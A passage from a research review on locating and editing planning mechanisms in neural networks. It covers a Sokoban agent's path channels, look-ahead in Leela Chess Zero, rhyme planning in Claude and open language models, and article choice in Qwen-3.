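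In this competition, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at every square, and the most active one wins. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, a slight initial difference grew until only one route was left. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't suppress each other this way, so the network can store a second box's later move across the same square in another direction. Once the first box has passed, the second box's move transfers to the short-term channel.

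Finally, the agent has to get into position to push the box. Agent-movement channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, and add a path leading the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the last part of the network reads it. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting weights.

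### New routes and longer routes, but the same goal

Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could write a different move into them. They counted an intervention as successful if it could make the agent take any of the alternative actions. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 probes. The "best case" column uses a similarly generous count, and the last column gives the average over individual attempts.

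| What the intervention edits | Channels | Probes, best case | Probes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, spread over all squares | 99.7% | – | – |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% | – | – |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% | – | – |
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Next box | – | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Next target | – | 13.2% | 4.6% |

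Direct editing was only slightly better than the probes for box movement, with overlapping margins of error, but its advantage was much larger for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the agent-movement channels still scored only 53.2%, because these channels have an effect only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

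Edits to the channels for the next action had the highest success rate. Such an edit overrides a single move and needn't change the route, so someone who chose where to intervene by success rate alone would edit the network's output instead of its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the network's weights to make its plans longer. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. With a simple replacement for its final part, it can run on larger boards, but there the activation along a path faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the two ends of a long route never met. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by a constant kept the activation from fading so soon, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. The constant is given as 1.4 in the main text, but 1.2 is probably correct, because in the appendix the network solves the level at 1.2 and gets stuck in a loop at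 1.4, unable to backtrack.

This edit was less precise than the phrase "scaling the extension kernels" suggests. The researchers multiplied all the kernels that update the hidden state from earlier hidden states. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Understanding the mechanism let them diagnose the problem, but the best repair also changed kernels outside the part they had identified.

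None of these experiments changed the agent's goal. In the detour experiments, success still required the agent to put every box on a target. The closest attempt was the 2024 intervention on the next target, which worked 4.6% of the time on average. Even if it had always worked, it would only have changed which of the real targets came next, which the retargeting proposal would class as a subgoal.

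The path-channel work suggests where one might try to change the network's goal. Eight channels mainly represent the locations of targets and other objects, and backward paths start at the targets. The extension kernels work the same way on every square, so falsely marking an empty square as a target in those eight channels might well make paths grow towards it. None of the three Sokoban papers reports this experiment. If it worked, it would move a target, but the network's task would still be to push boxes onto targets. A quite different goal, such as trapping boxes in corners, would have no existing representation from which paths could start.

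In the conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. They consider the DRC a concrete example of a learned optimiser. That conclusion is stronger than their 2024 one, when they reported with low confidence that the network did not search, because they had found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans. The competition between path channels now provides some of that missing evidence.

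But the values in these channels don't quite match the network's training reward. Each step reduces the reward, so a short route should be worth more than a long one. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, so it seems to have no stored preference for them that anyone could find and edit. The researchers also can't yet explain what makes it switch from one box to another, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan.

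### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. Normally, its network guides a separate search program that explores many lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats the board's 64 squares as tokens, and any square can attend to any other. Given a position, it computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, it is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

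Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, each with a single best line of play. They count each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. For every puzzle, they searched for a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They used the weaker network to avoid changes detectable by any simple rule of thumb. They then patched internal states from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

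They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. Leela's current move therefore depends on information at the destination of a future move.

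Attention head 12 in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only the attention weight between those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer lines, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from copying information out of the third move's destination, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. A probe modelled on the head in layer 12 predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

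These interventions damage look-ahead, so they show that Leela relies on the information, but not that writing in a different future move would make Leela play towards it. Bush and colleagues did the equivalent with routes in Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues also did not work out the algorithm behind the look-ahead or test whether Leela compares several lines of play. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

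Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination and extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's destination mattered in most types of puzzle. The seventh's had a small effect and seems close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead, since a probe for it did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 also copies information back from these later moves, but it matters most when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer is more active in other positions. In some types of puzzle, patching any single head made little difference.

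Information about the opponent's moves is also easy to read but hard to use for control. Probes could find the destination squares of the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's own destination squares. Cruz suggests that Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square does not capture.

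Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers alternatives, using about 600 puzzles in which it gave two first moves similar probabilities. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Of the look-ahead experiments, this one comes closest to redirecting Leela's choice, but it only shifts the balance between two moves that were already likely. Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

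### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

Even if researchers located Leela's look-ahead completely, they might still mispredict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its internal state after each layer to see which move it would choose there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but Leela's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests of look-ahead on them. Look-ahead appeared to be working normally. The third move's destination was again unusually important, the same head copied information from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

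The change came late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the favourite just before the final MLP. The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter ones. To investigate this, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favours a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king:

preference for c = Σ_m π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

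Here π(m) is the probability that the layer assigns to move m. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. The researchers then calculated the direction in the internal state that most increases a given preference, and steered against it. The best result came from steering at layer 13, just before the final layer, to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

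Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective does not explain the lost solutions. They argue that Leela learned a preference for safe play that is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. The most useful intervention was therefore on this preference rather than on the look-ahead, which had already found the right move.

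It is less clear that the steering specifically removed the override. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering seems to have made its play more aggressive in general. Puzzles reward aggression far more often than ordinary games do, and even on the puzzles, Leela failed 129 that it had previously solved, while solving 519 new ones. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the mechanism behind the preference for safe play, so they can steer against that preference but do not yet know which weights would need editing.

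## Rhyming couplets: one behaviour, several reported locations

Rhyming couplets follow a fixed rule, as board games do, but in ordinary language. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so if a model plans, researchers know roughly what the plan contains and when it takes effect. They can also try to change the rhyme and check automatically whether the ending changes to match. Several groups have used couplets for these reasons and have reported three different places where an intervention changes the ending: the newline between the two lines, the last word of the first line, and the token just before the rhyming word.

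### A rabbit at the newline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the circuit back from "rabbit", they found important parts of it at the newline, before the second line had begun. They had expected improvisation, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

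The study used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. Features on "it", the end of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". At the newline, these rhyme features activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

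A circuit of this kind describes a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The circuit for the word "like" helps explain why the earlier words changed. In it, the "rabbit" features promoted other features that usually precede comparisons, and these made "like" more probable. The same representation therefore influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it, which is backward planning.

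To test where the plan is located, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from a different poem, at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, even where the word broke the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

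This is still some of the best evidence that a language model has a place where someone can change its plan. The researchers chose the new word, and the model wrote a line that led up to it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether their transcoder had missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

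The result about location also applies only to features for particular planned words, which are normally active only at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues moved these features from token to token. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team did not analyse the model's state at the last word of the first line. That state might carry other information, such as the sound to be rhymed, and changing that information would also redirect the ending.

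### Editing a description of the plan

Anthropic researchers later returned to the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 and a method that needs no catalogue of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an internal state and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the state. With h for the original state:

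description = verbalizer(h)

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The loss is low only if the description preserves enough information for the reconstructor to recover the state.

The verbalizer receives a state in a fixed prompt, in the position where a word's vector would normally go, and continues the prompt with a text description. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the model that stops at the layer the state came from, takes this description as input. A final learned step converts the reconstructor's state at the last token into an estimate of h.

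Training has two stages because an untrained verbalizer has never been given such a vector in place of a word and writes nonsense. In the first stage, another model summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely approximate the original state, while the reconstructor keeps learning from its errors. A penalty on drifting too far helps keep the descriptions readable.

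Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean state‖²

A method that always guessed the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, so even the finished systems lose a good deal of each state.

This training does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions include made-up details. The one for the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentions a rabbit, but it also quotes a sentence about painting in a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and ignore stray details. They developed the method mainly for auditing models, and used the couplet to check that the content of the descriptions is causally connected to what the model writes.

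For this check, they edited the description at the newline. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting states, Δ, gave them a direction for steering, which they added at the newline only:

h_new = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α set high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

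Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one their method was trained on. It may be spread over several tokens, of which they steered only one. Or the reconstructor may have produced an inaccurate version of the edited state. Either of the first two would mean they intervened in the wrong place or in too few places, but if the third is right, they may have chosen the right place. Repeating the experiment at other layers and tokens would help to separate these explanations.

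The edit itself may be part of the problem. The prompt still mentioned a carrot and called for a rhyme with "grab it", so the steered state conflicted with the prompt. The edit also changed more than the planned word. If it made the model treat the poem as being about cheese, the model might choose a mouse at the end of the line without having planned it at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues' intervention is more targeted, because it acted only on features for the candidate words.

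### Steering 23 open models

Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on the same models. Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ake". For each group, they computed the steering vectors from 85 first lines and tested them on another 20, with 50 continuations per test line.

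They steered either at the last word of the first line or at the newline. Steering at the last word worked in every model, typically in the early layers. In most models, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and in those two models it was somewhat less effective than steering at the last word.

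Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the words before a rhyme to suit it. They took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the final word. They then asked the model to continue the fragment without seeing the first line, so it had no rhyme to match. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit an ending in "-ick", it should produce such a word more often than chance. All the models did. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

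In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the output only at certain points, usually towards the end. The researchers examined such points in four couplets, where steering had changed which phrase the model preferred. Transferring only the steered outputs of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the change. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the information the heads had copied into particular words.

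Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in such models and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters. The regeneration test supports this if planning means choosing some words to suit an upcoming rhyme. The steering results are harder to interpret, because the place where steering worked in every model is also the place where the prompt specifies the rhyme.

### A changed plan or a changed prompt

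In the early layers, a model's state at the last word of the first line still largely represents that word. Steering that state from "-ick" to "-ain" may do little more than make the model continue as if the line had ended in "pain" instead of "brick". A model that improvised, and looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would respond the same way.

An example from Ma and Rui shows how close this comes to editing the text. They took a line ending in "dark" and replaced the first-layer state at that word with the state for "night". The model then wrote a line ending in "light", as it probably would have if a user had typed "night" instead.

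The regeneration test is better evidence of planning because it concerns the words before the rhyme, but it doesn't show when the plan formed. If the two heads in Gemma2 9B retrieve the rhyme when only a few words remain, the model can fit those words to the rhyme without having planned the line from the start. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar late lookup in the larger Qwen-3 models, where steering at the end of the first line produces the new rhyme about 40% of the time but shows little backward planning.

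It also matters whether an experiment changes the rhyme's sound or the choice of word. The prompt fixes the sound, so a representation of the sound is information about the task. The model still has to choose the word, because "rabbit" and "habit" both fit the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on that choice, whereas most of the experiments on open models changed the sound.

Maar and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the two. They steered between "night" and "light" at the newline, and because these words rhyme, the sound stayed the same. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. They document this for only one prompt, with vectors computed from a handful of examples. Still, it is some evidence that the newline in an open model can hold information about the model's own choice of word. Because the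 effect was weaker in the smaller model, they suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge as models get larger.

### The rhyme that moves in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui compared what they could read at the newline with what they could change there. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word, and measured how much more accurate the probes were at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap, but the largest ones did. Taken alone, these results suggest that the largest model in each family prepares its rhyme at the newline.

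They then patched in states from prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the last word was very effective in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching at the newline began to work at about the same depth, and produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the last word worked in every layer, and patching at the newline did almost nothing.

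Replacing the states in all layers at once produced an equally clear difference. The table shows the share of 100 completions that took on the new rhyme for some of the models.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
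| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |

Neither size nor the way the models split text into tokens can alone explain this pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model is larger than Gemma-3-27B but does not use the newline. The Gemma models have a separate token for the newline, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it, but Gemma-3-12B shows no effect. Ma and Rui leave open what in the architecture or training of Gemma-3-27B makes the difference.

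They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word, and replaced the outputs of the top few together. With up to three heads, there was almost no effect. With five, all in layers 28 and 30, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of completions, an effect that testing heads one at a time would have missed.

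In a stricter version of the test, Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run, so that the only new information was what had travelled from the last word through these heads. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs. Adding more heads weakened the effect, to 32% for the top 15. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on five pairs of prompts.

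These experiments provide more evidence about routing than about planning. The prompts that Ma and Rui list already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they counted only whether the line ended in the new rhyme. The results therefore show that the newline's state influences a later word, which is forward planning, but not that it also shapes the words in between.

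Gemma-3-27B can rhyme well without attending to the newline, though the term "handoff" might also suggest that it depends on that position once the rhyme has moved there. Maar and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from later tokens to the newline, the last word, or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both. It still rhymed and planned well when they blocked only one, though it scored highest on the regeneration test when they blocked neither. Overwriting the newline is often enough to impose a different rhyme, but blocking attention to it does not stop the model from finding the original one.

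### A replication and its correction

Éric Jacopin tested the original claim on small open models and at first reported that it held there too. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied Lindsey and colleagues' design to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the features for a poem's own rhyme, injecting a feature for another word, and repeating this at every token. One poem broke off after "And found a hidden passage", where a word rhyming with "about" was due. Injecting a feature for "around" left that word's probability at about 5 in 100 million at every token except one, where it rose to 0.457.

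This looks like the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it involved a different token, the last one in the prompt, directly before the word the model was about to write. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin stated that the effective site in these models is the final prompt token and that the newline is inert. The correction also withdrew an analysis in which rhyme features had seemed active, because the code had read the model's state at the wrong point within the layer.

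Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then split the original finding into three claims: that an intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the planned word. The study covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven, the intervention worked at a single position, which was the final prompt token in six and the token before it in the seventh. In five of the seven, the intervention did not raise the injected word's probability enough to change what the model would write.

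Random features also had their largest effects at the final token, though these were far smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, no random feature raised the probability of its favoured word above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the chosen feature. A sharp peak at one position can arise just because that position is next to the output, so it is weak evidence of a planning site.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran another test with prompts that ended at the newline, where the model had to write a whole line. Steering at the newline now had a very strong effect, but only on the next word. With "around" injected, Gemma 2 2B began its line with that word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

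When Jacopin excluded every line containing the inserted word, "around", the number of lines ending in the "-ound" group fell from 17 without steering to 0 with steering. Counting all lines would have made steering look modestly successful, because the total rose from 21 to 38, but many of those lines merely repeated "around".

All these tests relied on transcoder features, which might have missed the plan. Jacopin's last test instead replaced the newline's entire state, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test would have detected a true rate of 1.4%. The two newline states differed, so the newline contained information about the earlier word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

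Nainani and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using the carrot couplet itself. The version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the features they examined passed their test for planning. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final token. Their working hypothesis is that these cues combine late to select the rhyme.

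### Why small models can be steered in one study and not in another

The studies mostly agree about the newline. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2, found it only in Gemma 3 27B, and Jacopin found none in four models smaller than either. The studies conflict on the last word of the line to be rhymed. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme from that position in every model they tested, while Jacopin's injections at the same position in similar small models had no effect.

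The two interventions probably change different things. Maar and colleagues' vectors capture how a model's state at that word differs between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, so adding one changes the sound information that later attention heads retrieve. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, so adding one makes the model more likely to write "around" without changing how it represents the sound of the word already written. The "around" feature also comes from layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, whereas steering at the last word works mainly in early layers. By layer 22, the heads that retrieve the rhyme may already have done so.

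In the earlier paper, Jacopin reported that six methods acting directly on the residual stream failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. One of them used average differences between rhyme groups, much as Maar and colleagues did, but Jacopin applied it at the final prompt token and counted a success only when one particular word became the model's top prediction. Maar and colleagues intervened a line earlier and accepted any word with the right rhyme. Jacopin first concluded that planning was visible only through transcoder features, but the July correction limits this claim to the six methods tested.

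The failure of full patching at the final token needs a similar explanation. Replacing the whole state at that token after the last layer with the state from another poem must make the model give the same prediction it gave for that poem. So a patch that fails to produce the target word must have been applied at an earlier layer, or taken from a poem for which the model's top prediction was a different word.

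Jacopin also tried to reproduce Maar and colleagues' results in three models. Steering halved the share of lines that rhymed in Llama 3.2 3B, from 60% to 30%, but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin added the vector at the last token and at a fixed depth of about 80% of the layers, and describes this as Maar and colleagues' exact protocol. But Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and position in each model, and found that steering small models worked best at the last word and in earlier layers. Their results suggest that a late intervention at the last token should do little in those models, so the mixed outcome is weak evidence against them.

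Jacopin also objects that the steering vectors differ about tenfold in length between models, so the same multiplier produces disturbances of very different sizes. Maar and colleagues had already argued that a vector made from a model's own states has a natural scale. The objection matters for ranking models, but less for whether steering at the last word works at all.

Jacopin gives three possible explanations for the negative results: planning at the newline may require a larger model, the plan may exist in a form the tools cannot detect, or the small models may improvise. The patching test is evidence against the second for Gemma 2 2B, because it replaced everything at the newline, including any undetected plan. The test cannot rule out a plan stored at another token. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models and does not claim to have refuted planning in larger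 ones.

### Intervening when the site moves

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes at the newline, but intervening there in Llama-3.1-70B would not change the rhyme. A probe would not reveal this difference, because it can read the rhyme at the newline in both Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, although only Gemma-3-27B has a causal planning site there. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model lacks that site too. Anyone who wants to intervene therefore has to test each model causally, and it would be prudent to repeat the test after further training.

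The last word of the first line is a more portable but less useful target. Changing it is effectively changing the request, which people can already do by editing the prompt. It would not help with a plan that the model formed itself and that no single word in the prompt determined. Intervening at the final token can force the next word, much as editing the next-action channels in Sokoban forced a single move, but by then the model has already written everything that led up to that word.

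The newline in the two Claude models comes closest to a suitable target for intervening on a plan, because changing the state there, before the line began, altered a choice the prompt had left open. Success rates of about 70% and 50% would still be low for a safety measure. The blocking experiment on Gemma-3-27B adds another difficulty, because a model may have a second route to the same information. Overwriting one position can be enough to impose a new rhyme, but preventing the original rhyme would also require intervening on the last word.

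Patching uses few prompts and no auxiliary network, so finding the site again in a new model need not take much compute. But Ma and Rui could write two prompts that differed in one word, and they knew which rhyme each should produce. For a plan that a model forms on its own, researchers may not know what the alternative would be or how to write a prompt that leads to it.

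## Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming: planning by a few words in open models

A rhyme plan has to last for most of a line, but a plan can also reach only two words ahead, where the planned word determines the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen studied these short plans through the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded which article the models produced next.

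The experiment used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 for nouns that take "a" and 105 for nouns that take "an". Each prompt began with a completed example about a different noun, because without one the models tended not to continue with an article. Every model chose "a" for more than 80% of the descriptions where it was correct, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". The table shows the models' results on the "an" descriptions and how many features for the coming noun were active.

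| Qwen-3 model | Share of "an" cases answered correctly | Active features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | More than 80% | Many in both cases |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the smaller models generally wrote the intended noun more than 60% of the time. A companion task asks how many animals remain after some have left, so the model must write "is" before "1" and "are" before any larger number. Models too small to choose the right verb still got the subtraction right, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it didn't influence their choice of the verb before it.

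### Features for a noun that hasn't appeared

In the circuits of the larger models, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen collected these planning features automatically. They included a feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the coming noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activate it most.

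When a model had correctly chosen "an", the researchers set its planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When it should have chosen "an" but hadn't, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". As a control, they intervened on the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same word. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

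The effect appears only for "an" because the model defaults to "a". That article is more common in English and in the test, so the default is usually right whatever the noun. Removing the features for "biologist" leaves the default in place, and the answer stays correct. The model needs the noun only when the right article is "an", so a test that used only nouns with "a" would have suggested that the planning features do nothing.

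A simpler explanation for the boost may be that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the two often occur together, without an intermediate step that selects the article. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them hurt the right answer as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

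The researchers also boosted the planning features while models continued a children's story. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This helps fill a gap, since the main experiments measured only the article's probability, not whether the noun changed. It also suggests that the features influence the choice of article only when the sentence already calls for one.

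### What is missing in the middle-sized models

Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanisms in the 4B and 8B models "nascent". The evidence suggests that these models wrongly write "a" because they don't activate their planning features enough, rather than because those features have no working connection to the choice of article. Far fewer planning features are active when the models make this mistake, and boosting the active ones raises the probability of "an". The connection seems to be there already, so a model can contain a usable place to intervene before its behaviour shows reliable planning.

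The mechanism extends unevenly to other kinds of grammar. On the "is" and "are" task, the 8B and 14B models scored perfectly, and interventions on features for the coming number worked much as they had for articles. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Few planning features were active there, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in up to 52.2% of cases, though this test used only ten sentences.

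Maar and colleagues also tested articles and reached a different conclusion about size. They wrote questions for 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a". They steered 23 models at the question mark from one noun towards the other. They report that this changed both the answer and the words leading up to it, and that planning appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters. But a steering vector made from "eye" and "heart" questions contains every difference between the two sets, possibly including a direct preference for one article. Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed to rule out that kind of shortcut, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

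### Little preparation for a rhyme

To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics to complete. Qwen-3-14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted. It mostly looked up the rhyme only partway through the second line, when features that signal the approaching end of a line became active and attention heads then fetched the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Boosting these features near the start of the second line made models larger than the smallest rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them cut the share of rhymes to below 20%.

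To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line and let it write the second. They removed the last word of the second line and had the steered model fill it in, then did the same with the second line the model had written without steering. If the model had chosen its words to suit the new rhyme, the steered line should have led to that rhyme more often than the unsteered one, but both led to it about equally often.

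This seems to contradict the regeneration test of Maar and colleagues, which found preparation for the rhyme in every model, including Qwen-3 models. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could point to a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, which gave the model a strong cue to the rhyme regardless of the words before it. Their test could therefore miss a small amount of preparation.

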